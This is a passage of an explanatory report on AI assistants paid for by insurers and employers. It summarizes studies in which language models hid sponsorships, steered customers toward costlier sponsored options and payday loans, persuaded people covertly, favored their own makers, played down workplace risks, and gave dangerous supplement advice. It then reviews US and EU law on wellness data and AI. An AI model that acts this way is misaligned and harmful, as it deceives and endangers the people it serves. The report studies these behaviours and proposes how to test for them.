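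| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer chose another | Described it more favorably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

The figures for the second experiment are averages of the paper's detailed results, because its summary figures sometimes describe a single condition. For example, the abstract's 94 percent for GPT-5.1 is that model's highest rate of mentioning the sponsored flight. For Claude Opus 4.5, the text gives rates of 28 and 50 percent, but the detailed results range from 56 to 90 percent.

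Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the expensive sponsored flight, and it hardly ever oversold it. But it almost never told customers about the sponsorship, even though nothing in the system prompt required secrecy. Grok disclosed the sponsorship most often but also promoted the sponsored flight most strongly.

The models left out the price less often, in an average of 21 percent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and older models such as GPT-3.5 accounted for much of that. Qwen-3 Next left it out in 24 percent of such replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Wu and colleagues also found no false statements about the flights' cost, duration or stops, so an insurer that tested its assistant only for factual accuracy would miss most of this behavior.

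### Richer and poorer customers

The models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers in 64 percent of trials and to poorer ones in 49 percent. The gap was much wider for Gemini 3 Pro, at 65 and 8 percent. The paper's introduction gives 74 and 27 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but those figures don't fit the model's overall average of 37 percent.

The well-off customers, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, were flying to concerts and retreats, while the poorer ones, such as warehouse and fast food workers, had family emergencies or trouble with a landlord. The models may have responded partly to the reason for the trip.

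A follow-up experiment separated these by telling the model how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues then fitted an equation that works much like the weight λ in the sore hip example:

log-odds = *a* − *b* × (extra price / customer's wealth) + *g* × (commission earned)

The log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The term *a* is the model's general lean toward that flight, *b* is its sensitivity to the customer's cost, and *g* is its sensitivity to the company's gain. After the researchers put both on a comparable scale, *g*/*b* corresponds to λ. For GPT-4o with reasoning, *b* was 0.90 and *g* was 0.07, so λ was only about 0.08. Its general lean alone corresponded to recommending the sponsored flight 77 percent of the time. The model mostly did as the prompt asked, and the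 size of the company's commission had little effect on its recommendations.

If insurers' assistants work the same way, one sentence asking them to favor cheaper clinics could influence them more than any description of how much the insurer would save.

Letting models reason before answering did not reliably help customers. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 18 percentage points for well-off customers and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, though the drop could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking. Its average with and without extended thinking was 28 percent, which implies a rate of about 56 percent without it.

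In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 47 percent of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. All ten recommended it more often to well-off customers. With GPT-3.5, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, whereas raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed it by no more than five.

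The replication supports the general pattern better than the exact rates. Maier and colleagues used a language model to judge which flight each reply recommended, and when they had a smaller model judge the same replies, the average rose from 47 to 71 percent. They also report a close match with the original lean of GPT-3.5, but they seem to have compared a probability with log-odds. On the same scale, the two figures are 86 and 69 percent.

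### Payday loans and orders to put the customer first

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would promote services that customers didn't need or that could hurt them. When a student asked for help with a math problem, every model solved it. But Gemini 3 Pro also advertised a sponsored study service in 39 percent of its replies and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 25 percent, while GPT-5.1 never did.

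The results were different when customers were short of money and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans. The system prompt instructed the model to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. GPT-5.1 suggested them in 71 percent of its replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in at most 1 percent, while all the other models did so in more than 60 percent. A payday loan might be the least bad option for one test user, who needed insulin for a younger brother, but it is harder to see how it would help another, who had just gambled away their savings.

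In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring counted any mention of the loans as promotion, even a warning. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

A deployer can also tell the model whose interests to put first. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interests, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it sometimes. DeepSeek-R1 recommended it about half the time for one of the two groups of customers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often than without the instruction, often at rates above 90 percent.

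Maier and colleagues found that the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent. Telling the model to act only for the website raised the rate to just 47 percent, so by default it was already behaving almost as if it worked for the website alone. The researchers also found that customers could protect themselves much better with a short request of their own.

### Whether people notice

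These tests show what models recommend, but a customer can ignore a recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22 percent of people picked one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, the share was only slightly higher, at 27 percent. It rose to 61 percent when Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade people. The effect was similar across five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had been fairly restrained with the flights. One likely reason for the difference is that Salvi and colleagues gave a direct order, whereas Wu and colleagues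 made a suggestion.

Only 22 percent of people in the persuasion group noticed any bias. In another group, the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent. Fewer people in that group chose a sponsored book (41 percent), but only 15 percent noticed any bias.

The chatbots persuaded people partly by playing down the alternatives. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and added warnings and reservations to the unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, although the researchers did not vary these tactics at random. An insurance assistant could similarly write three warm paragraphs about physical therapy, then mention the option to appeal in one flat sentence with a warning about the paperwork.

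The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books should have been about as good as the rest. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people in every group were about equally likely to keep the book. A payer's preferred treatment could be better or worse for the patient, and accepting the wrong treatment does more harm than choosing the wrong book.

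One group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In this group, 56 percent still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. The two groups were in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

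Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that this disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive in conversations about public policy. Some participants instead saw a label that identified the chatbot as an AI, but 98 percent of people without any label already knew that. Disclosing intent gives people a reason to doubt the argument, while people who see a label on a product or a surgeon have to work out for themselves that the description next to it may be slanted too.

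### Favoring the model's maker

A model can also favor the company that built it, even when no deployer tells it to. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. The shift is small, and benchmarks don't capture everything that makes a product useful.

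*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories involving seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favorably than models from other companies did. The paper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete partiality toward the maker, xAI's models scored about 0.15.

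This bias probably matters little when a member asks about a hip surgeon, since the model's maker has no stake in which surgeon the member picks. It could matter more if the member asks whether to trust the assistant, or whether another company's chatbot would give better advice. The study tested some of the newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none of the experiments tested a model released since mid-2026, so current assistants may behave better or worse.

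### Assistants that serve management

Employers' goals can affect a model's judgment even when the goals sound harmless. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of an assistant at a manufacturing company. Each model read an ambiguous report. In one example, minor workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the report included a reassuring comment from the company's safety coordinator. Some system prompts included a paragraph that made profit the model's main objective but also warned it not to overlook serious risks.

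The models recommended telling the board in 74 percent of cases without that paragraph and in 61 percent with it. When it was included, they also rated the same risks as less severe. Some models changed a great deal, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed in how readily they accepted the reassurance.

A further experiment replaced profit with other objectives. Telling models to maximize efficiency or growth made them about 10 points more likely to dismiss a risk, and telling them to use "sound business judgment" had a similar effect. A safety objective made almost no difference. The effect of a profit objective also appeared in five other industries, including healthcare.

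The reports were deliberately ambiguous, so a dismissal wasn't necessarily a mistake. A board that hears about every minor injury may stop paying attention, and some of the lost warnings may have been unnecessary. Still, an employee who tells a workplace assistant about back pain from a new packing line would want to know that the word "efficiency" in the assistant's prompt could affect how seriously it treats the complaint.

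*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested models without instructing them to favor anyone. The models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending, for example on research. A document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. The system prompt varied only in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

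The models recommended larger cuts when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to reach it. The increase was 8.1 percentage points of the budget when they reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points when they reported to the auditor. That 3.8-point difference could be due to chance. A follow-up that kept the chief executive in charge provides better evidence. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 when it went to another executive. The effect varied between models, and three of the eight showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus.

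A benefits manager whose bonus depends on medical spending might therefore get slanted advice from an assistant without asking for it. But this was advice to a manager, so it doesn't show that a model would give worse help to an employee who came to it with a health problem.

### Selling supplements to patients

*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested models as sales assistants in several fields, including health supplements. The system prompts ranged from neutral to one that made revenue the only measure of success and banned warnings that might put customers off. Another model played the customer, and a third scored how far the assistant put sales ahead of safety.

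Under the extreme prompt, Grok 4.1 failed badly in 54 percent of the health conversations, Mistral Large in 40 percent and Gemini 3 Pro in 24 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no such failures in health. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Most models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater.

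An insurer is unlikely to write such a crude prompt, and there were only seven health scenarios. But one of the worst conversations happened under the mildest commercial prompt, which only suggested mentioning premium products when appropriate. In it, Grok advised a health influencer to market a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

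The success of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shows that a model can keep working for a company and still refuse to endanger its customers. But such refusals may not protect an insurer's members in subtler conflicts, such as whether to try physical therapy or file an appeal.

### How far this applies to employers and insurers

None of these experiments tested a model as a health plan's assistant with orders to reduce claims. The customer service simulation described earlier, in which a small Llama model lied in about half of its dialogues, came closer because some of its cases involved health insurance claims. But that model was far weaker than the ones large insurers can use.

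An airline that sponsors a booking site gains when the customer pays more, but an insurer's interests often match the member's, because a cheaper clinic saves both of them money. In the flight experiment, Wu and colleagues set the customer's interests against the company's in every trial. An insurance assistant faces many questions on which the two sides' interests agree, so its overall rate of bad advice could be far lower than in that experiment, even if it behaved just as badly when interests did conflict.

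Insurers may also have more reason than airlines to care what happens to the customer afterward. An insurer that talks a member out of necessary treatment may have to pay for a worse illness later, if the member is still with the company, while an airline loses nothing if a passenger overpays for a flight.

In other ways, the experiments may understate the risk. The flight assistant always had the cheaper flight on its list, but an insurer's directory may leave out a suitable surgeon. The insurer's assistant may also have the member's diagnoses and past claims, and an employer could add salary and job title. Since models changed their recommendations after learning that someone was a neurosurgeon or worked in a warehouse, such details could affect whom the assistant tells about an appeal. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that help patients get care, notes that people in households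 with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, so the assistant's advice could matter most to them.

The member also has less freedom to ignore the advice than a traveler shown a sponsored flight, who can decline it without penalty. An employee who skips a program that the assistant recommends may face a surcharge, which could make even a neutral suggestion feel like an order.

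### An experiment on a payer-funded assistant

A good test would start with several hundred realistic questions from members and the plan documents needed to answer them. Patient advocates, doctors and insurance specialists would agree in advance on what a good answer must include. In some questions, the payer and the member would want the same thing, such as a cheaper equivalent drug. In others, the member would have strong grounds for an appeal or a costly operation. The test should also include weak appeals and unnecessary operations, so that an assistant couldn't score well by always recommending the most expensive care.

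Researchers would then change one sentence of the system prompt at a time. In one version they would give no financial goal, in another they would ask the assistant to keep costs down, and in a third they would mention that part of the vendor's fee depends on lower claims. In a fourth, they could tie the fee to something the answer can't affect, such as how quickly the vendor pays its own suppliers. This fourth version, similar to a check So and Imas used, would show whether the models respond to the incentive itself or to any mention of money. The researchers should also vary the member's pay and illness while holding constant the medical facts that determine the right answer.

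The main measure should be whether the member learns about every option that matters. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of material on coverage and appeals, warns that a model could wrongly convince a patient that an appeal can't succeed, so researchers should score false discouragement separately from failing to mention an option. They could also compare how many words and warnings the assistant gives each option, and check whether it discloses who pays for the assistant. People who don't know which prompt produced an answer should check a large sample of the scores, because the choice of AI judge changed the results for flights so much.

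If a neutral assistant mentioned a valid appeal 80 percent of the time, detecting a fall to 75 percent would take roughly 1,100 conversations with each version of the prompt, and more if many of them used the same question. Running that many conversations with a language model is cheap. The conversations should run to several turns, because a member may ask about an appeal only after the first suggestion fails. Some should end in a task with a checkable result. In one *BABA-Bench* case, the AI has to find out which plan pays for a patient's walker, get a prescription and order the walker. It can fail by not getting the walker or by getting it through an invalid route.

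Testing a model alone would miss the effects of an insurer's directory, documents and booking tools. The insurer could let researchers run the same questions through its live assistant and through a copy without the financial instructions, then repeat the comparison after each update to check for changes.

The insurer could also randomly assign members to one version or the other, as long as doctors had judged both safe. For every member, the researchers would record appeals filed and won, days until treatment, and how much the member and the plan each spent. Six months later, they would ask members about their pain and ability to walk.

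## What the law lets payers see, reward and punish

If an employee in the United States tells a company-funded coach that she has started drinking again, who can read the conversation depends more on whether the coach is part of her health plan than on how private the subject is. The Affordable Care Act caps what an employer can pay her for reaching a step target, but not what it can pay her for filling in a questionnaire. European regulators have focused more on data than on payments, and few rules anywhere apply to the advice a coach gives.

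### From the sensor to the employer

Suppose a ring records that an employee slept badly. The reading goes to the ring's maker, then to a wellness vendor's app, and perhaps to the health plan and, in some form, the employer. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers health plans, most health care providers and the contractors that handle data for them (business associates), but not employers in their role as employers.

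According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA protects wellness data if the program is part of the employer's group health plan, for example because it lowers premiums. If the employer offers the same program directly, HIPAA doesn't protect the data it collects. HHS last reviewed this guidance in 2015, and it doesn't mention chat logs. Applying the same principles to them gives roughly these answers:

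| Who provides the assistant | Does HIPAA cover the chat log? |
|---|---|
| A health insurer or an employer's health plan | Yes |
| A vendor working for the health plan | Yes, as a business associate |
| An employer, as a perk outside the health plan | Usually not |
| A life insurer | No |
| A general-purpose chatbot that the user chose | Usually not |

The third row has an exception. Fox Rothschild's *Beware* points out that a wellness program can itself count as a group health plan if it provides medical care. A chatbot that sends people articles about sleep probably doesn't count, but one that connects them with nurses who treat them might.

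A health plan can share some identifiable data with an employer that helps run the plan, without the employee's written permission. HHS says the employer must first agree to keep the staff who administer the plan separate from everyone else, to protect electronic data with firewalls or similar barriers, and not to use the data for employment decisions. An employer that doesn't help run the plan can generally get only a list of who is enrolled and a summary of claims to use in seeking premium bids or changing the plan.

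If the assistant belongs to the health plan, these rules should stop a manager from reading an employee's chat about drinking, but they don't stop the plan from using it. HIPAA lets plans use members' data to coordinate care and tell people about alternative treatments, so an insurer can use a member's claims and messages to decide which clinic to recommend.

Outside HIPAA, employees have less protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an app maker that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have their own health privacy laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent for much of what they do with health data, but its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

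### What a team report can reveal

The regulations for the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally let an employer receive medical information from a wellness program only in aggregate form that is not reasonably likely to reveal anyone's identity. Aggregating the data well enough to protect identities is harder than it sounds.

Suppose a vendor sends a manager a monthly report, without names, on a team of 12. The March report shows that three members have high blood pressure. In April one person joins, nobody leaves, and the number rises to four. If nobody else's reading has changed, the manager can infer that the newcomer has high blood pressure.

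The manager can't be certain that nobody else's reading changed, but can make a good guess. Say that 25 percent of new hires have high blood pressure, and that each of the nine unflagged members has a 1 percent chance of being newly flagged in any month. To keep things simple, assume that nobody loses a flag. The chance that the newcomer is flagged and nobody else changes is 0.25 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.228. The chance that the newcomer is fine and exactly one other person changes is 0.75 × 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸, or about 0.062. The probability that the newcomer has high blood pressure is then

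0.228 / (0.228 + 0.062) ≈ 0.79

One extra number in a report has raised it from 25 to 79 percent.

A minimum group size of ten would not have prevented this. Rounding counts to the nearest five would have hidden the change from three to four, since both become five, but a change from seven to eight would have looked like a jump from five to ten. Adding a little random noise to each count works better, but makes the reports less accurate.

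An AI assistant makes the problem worse because a vendor can sort its conversations into hundreds of topics. If "fertility treatment" first appears on a department's list the month after someone transfers in, colleagues may guess who brought it up, even if the list shows no counts.

### Ceilings on rewards and surcharges

The Affordable Care Act limits health-contingent rewards in employer plans to 30 percent of the cost of coverage, or 50 percent for tobacco programs. That cost includes both the employer's and the employee's share of the premium, and the limit covers surcharges as well as discounts. If individual coverage costs $9,000 a year, an employer can make $2,700 depend on steps or blood pressure. An employee who normally contributes $1,500 could pay $4,200 with the full surcharge.

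The ceiling doesn't apply to participation rewards, so it largely didn't cover Yale's $1,300 fee for skipping checkups. An employer could also pay staff $100 a week to chat with an AI coach without reaching any limit under this law.

Employers must also give people a chance to earn a health-contingent reward at least once a year. A person who can't safely walk 7,000 steps must get another way to earn the full amount, and the plan must tell people that such alternatives exist. These duties would stop an employer from letting software surcharge everyone who misses a step target, without exceptions. The program also needs a reasonable chance of improving health, but this test is easy to pass. The programs in Illinois and at BJ's Wholesale Club would presumably have met it, though neither measurably improved anyone's health.

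The rules are stricter for insurance that people buy for themselves. An insurer like Oscar can vary an individual's premium only by age, location, family size and tobacco use, so it can't charge more to a member who ignores its assistant's advice to exercise.

Ordinary differences in what members pay for care don't count as wellness rewards. A plan can charge members $50 for a visit to one surgeon and $500 for a visit to another, as long as the terms are the same for everyone. The plan's assistant can point members to the cheaper surgeon.

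### When taking part is voluntary

The ADA restricts employers' disability questions and medical examinations, but makes an exception for voluntary health programs. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, decided that a program could still count as voluntary if it carried a reward or penalty of up to 30 percent of the cost of individual coverage.

AARP, which represents older Americans, sued the EEOC. In August 2017 a federal judge ruled in *AARP v. EEOC* that the agency had not adequately explained why it chose 30 percent, and later struck out that part of the rules, effective January 2019. In January 2021 the agency proposed allowing only very small incentives for many programs, such as a water bottle or a modest gift card, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks. Employers still had to keep programs voluntary, but they had no figure defining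 what counted as voluntary, and Yale's settlement didn't provide one.

A single percentage limit was a poor test of how much pressure a penalty puts on employees. A penalty of $2,700 is almost 11 percent of the pay of a full-time BJ's worker on $25,000 a year, but less than 3 percent for a manager on $100,000, who can afford to pay it to keep her medical history private. However, a limit tied to each person's pay would be harder for employers to administer, and a very low limit would rule out incentives that some employees welcome.

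The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bars employers from paying people to provide genetic information, which includes family medical history. If an AI coach asks an employee whether her father had diabetes, and she must answer to earn $50, the employer probably has a legal problem. The coach can still ask if she gets the $50 whether or not she answers. But a language model generates many of its follow-up questions during the conversation, so an employer that rewards completed conversations may not know in advance what it is paying people to disclose.

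On December 19, 2024, the EEOC published a fact sheet on wearables, including smart watches and rings that track employees' activities, according to Hunton's *EEOC Issues Wearable Technology Fact Sheet*. Groom Law Group's *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC’s New Wearable Devices Guidance* reported the agency's view that employers who use such devices to collect information about employees' physical or mental conditions may be conducting medical examinations under the ADA. An employer could then require a tracker only if it had a good job-related reason, but could offer one as part of a voluntary program.

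The EEOC has since withdrawn the fact sheet. It also removed a 2022 document on AI and disability law and a 2023 one on AI and other kinds of discrimination, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The ADA hasn't changed, and an employee can still sue over a compulsory tracker. But employers now have less guidance and perhaps less reason to expect the agency to act.

### The tobacco surcharge lawsuits

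Most of the recent litigation is about smokers. By August 2026, workers had filed more than 80 lawsuits over tobacco surcharges, over 30 of them since January, according to Groom Law Group's *Has the Wave of Tobacco Premium Surcharge Suits Hit a Wall* (2026). The surcharges are well below the ceiling of 50 percent of the cost of coverage. Target charged about $800 a year, which would be within the limit for any coverage costing more than $1,600. The disputes are mostly about the alternative employers must offer, usually a course on quitting.

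In *Plesha v. Ascension Health Alliance*, for example, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, the surcharge was $750 a year for anyone who had used tobacco in the past three years. Suppose an employee finishes a course on quitting tobacco halfway through the year, after paying $375. Workers argue that the law entitles her to the "full reward", so the employer must refund the $375. Many employers want only to stop charging her from then on.

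Courts disagree. In July 2026 judges in New Jersey and Texas ruled that the law doesn't require refunds, and the New Jersey judge also found that a worker who had never tried to take the course had no standing to sue over refunds. A Minnesota court dismissed the case against Target partly because it accepted the company's claim that its plan already provided refunds (McGuireWoods' *Target Corp.’s Tobacco Surcharge Win Highlights Limits of DOL Guidance*, 2026). Soon afterward, a Missouri judge let a similar case proceed. An Ohio judge has twice refused to dismiss a suit against Goodyear (Law360's *Goodyear Can't Get Redo On Toss Bid In Nicotine Fee Suit*), and a hospice company agreed to pay $800,000 to settle a case over a $600 surcharge (Law360's *Hospice Co. Strikes $800K Deal In Tobacco Surcharge Case*).

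These cases are part of a larger dispute over who must be offered an alternative. The ERISA Industry Committee (2026), which represents large employers, argues in an appeal brief that Congress required one only for people with a medical reason, and that regulators wrongly dropped this condition in 2013. Employers have a better chance with such arguments since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. If the committee wins, the effects could extend beyond smoking, and an employee with no medical reason for missing a blood pressure target might have no other way to avoid the surcharge.

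The committee also says that tobacco programs are central to workers' health. The trials at General Electric and elsewhere support paying people to quit, but they tested rewards and money from the researchers, not charges to smokers.

Appeals are pending in four federal circuits, and Groom Law Group expects decisions in 2027. One appeal, against the insurer Progressive, also concerns a surcharge on workers who refused COVID-19 vaccination (Law360's *6th Circ. Urged To Affirm Tobacco Fee Suit Toss*).

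An AI assistant could tell every smoker about the course on the first day of the year. That would help the smokers, but the employer would collect less in surcharges. Employers have to describe the alternative in the plan's written materials, but these rulings don't require a chatbot to mention it. A chatbot probably can't replace those materials. In the Texas case, the judge let a complaint about notice proceed because the employer had described its program in a benefits guide that disclaimed being a legal plan document. Oscar's assistant carries a warning that its answers may be wrong, so it seems even less adequate than the guide as a form of notice.

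### Why European regulators doubt employees' consent

American law mostly limits the size of incentives, while European regulators have doubted whether employees can freely agree to share health data with their employers. In Opinion 2/2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that employees are highly unlikely to be able to give valid consent to health tracking because they depend on their employers financially.

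The opinion also calls the tracking unlawful under the usual compromise, in which an outside company collects the data and gives the employer only aggregate information. It warns that an employer with more than a thousand staff could still use other information to identify individuals with high blood pressure or obesity.

The opinion does allow employers to give staff fitness trackers as gifts. In its example, the devices record steps, heartbeat and sleep. Only the employee and the company that provides the service should have access to the data, and the employer should check that company's privacy policy before choosing the device. An employer could fund an AI coach on the same terms. But it couldn't pay people for their step counts if that meant seeing the counts, and it might struggle to check whether the coach was improving anyone's health.

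The opinion isn't binding and interprets the law before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the GDPR also restricts the use of health data. The strictness disadvantages employees who would happily share their step counts for $20 a month. Regulators have decided, in effect, that it matters more to protect those who would feel unable to refuse.

### Insurers in Switzerland and Germany

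Insurance customers are usually freer than employees to refuse consent. Helsana, a Swiss insurer, had an app called Helsana+ that gave people points for various activities. They could exchange the points for cash or vouchers. Helsana reported more than 90,000 participants. The supplementary insurance company that ran the app asked participants, when they signed up, for consent to get their data from its sister companies, which provide compulsory basic insurance.

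The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that this consent was invalid and ordered the company to stop, according to its *Press release regarding judgment A-3548/2018* (2019). According to LawInside's *Le programme Helsana+*, the app could rely on people's consent for data they supplied themselves, but data from the compulsory insurers fell under stricter rules for federal bodies.

The Swiss data protection commissioner had also objected to cash rewards for people with only basic insurance, arguing that they amounted to a hidden premium refund. The court found that even if they did, this would not break data protection law. Helsana said the ruling confirmed that its approach was compatible with the health insurance law, but according to its summary, the court left that question open.

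In an American-style program, a ruling like this would stop an assistant from using a quick consent screen to collect claims data held by a public insurance scheme. A payer could still offer customers cash for step counts they choose to upload.

A German ruling goes further in limiting how insurers use data they already have. MLex's *German health insurer Debeka barred from using invoice diagnoses without consent* (March 2026) reported that the Federal Administrative Court had barred Debeka, a private insurer, from searching customers' invoices for diagnoses to invite them to voluntary prevention programs. The court accepted that the purpose was preventive care, but gave more weight to protecting sensitive data.

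Cigna's programs in the United States use AI to find members who may need help, and similar programs in Germany might now need consent first. Requiring consent would give patients more control, but someone with early heart disease who ignored the consent form could never hear about a program that would have helped him.

### Emotions, monitoring and pricing under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say employers can't use digital assistants to measure staff's anxiety from their stress levels, or use systems meant to detect burnout or depression. Medical and safety uses are exempt, but general monitoring of well-being isn't. An employer could monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use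 the results to judge that person's performance.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face, heartbeat or way of typing. The students' coach described earlier recorded their pauses while typing. An employer's coach would break the rule if it inferred from such pauses that someone was upset, but not if it inferred this from what the person wrote. People tell chatbots a great deal in their messages, and the GDPR still applies to these, especially if they concern health.

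The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers systems that infer emotions only as a side function, such as a tool for transcribing meetings. The ban does not cover a ring that reports poor sleep, because the Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states, not emotions. Nor does it cover an insurer that analyzes a customer's voice for emotion, although the Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk.

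Gig workers have wider protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. The directive bars digital labor platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, whether or not the data are biometric. A delivery company, for example, could not use software to search its couriers' chats with a wellness bot for signs of stress.

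The AI Act also classes many systems that monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk, along with those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (EIOPA's *The AI Act and Its Application in the Insurance Sector*). The duties for these systems include risk management and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)).

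The ban on inferring emotions did not change. On August 2, 2026, national authorities gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority.

Software that uses step counts to set life insurance premiums will have to meet the postponed rules when they apply. An assistant that only advises members about doctors probably won't count as a pricing system, even if its advice saves the insurer more money than a price change would.

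### State laws on AI

Several American states now limit the use of AI in coverage decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that denies or delays care for lack of medical necessity. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually since July 2026.

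These laws would stop an assistant from denying, on its own, a request for a hip operation. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay medical claims from their own funds, as many large ones do. An employee of such a company may therefore have fewer rights than a neighbor who uses the same insurer's assistant.

State employment laws do apply to those companies. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that lead to discrimination in decisions such as promotion and firing, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. Disabled staff could challenge a company's use of wellness scores in promotion decisions if it put them at a disadvantage. Another Illinois law, passed in August 2025, bans AI therapy, so an employer there can't offer a chatbot in place of a therapist, though it can offer one that gives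 general tips on stress.

### Steering by advice alone

An assistant could steer members toward what the payer prefers and still satisfy most of these rules, as long as it offers no reward, threatens no penalty and shares no chats with the employer.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing this. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission contrasts these with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. It says lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while brief and reversible harm might not unless it happens often. An assistant that deliberately hid an urgent cancer treatment could therefore break the law, while one that favored six weeks of physical therapy for a sore hip probably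 wouldn't.

The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to cause such harm. This might apply if an insurer's assistant targeted poorer members because they were less likely to appeal. The Commission says accidental bias doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but it can if a company knows about the bias, can expect significant harm and does nothing to correct it. An insurer that tests its assistant for such differences would therefore have to act on what it finds.

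In the United States, state insurance laws commonly forbid misrepresenting what a policy covers. These laws would apply to an assistant that told members they had no right to appeal, but wouldn't easily apply to one that left appeals out or put them last. Employers' health plans are also subject to ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires those who manage a plan to act in members' interests. Courts don't appear to have decided whether writing a chatbot's instructions counts as managing a plan.

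Federal rules require an employer's plan that denies a claim to explain in writing how to appeal. A member who asks the assistant before requesting a scan, and accepts its suggestion of therapy instead, has no denial to appeal and never gets that explanation.

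## Safeguards for assistants that someone else pays for

A health plan's denial letter has to explain how to appeal, but the plan's assistant doesn't have to repeat those instructions. Suppose an insurer adds the sentence "Do not mention appeals" to the assistant's system prompt. A member whose plan has just refused to pay for a hip scan skims the letter and asks the assistant what to do next.

Some safeguards that might help this member are already in use. Others have worked in experiments on different kinds of assistants, and several are only proposals.

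| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers' rules | Instructions that work against users | In use, but models don't always follow them |
| Duties of loyalty | Hidden conflicts of interest | Proposed for AI assistants |
| Bans on gag clauses | Orders to keep quiet about options | In force for doctors and pharmacists, with unclear effects |
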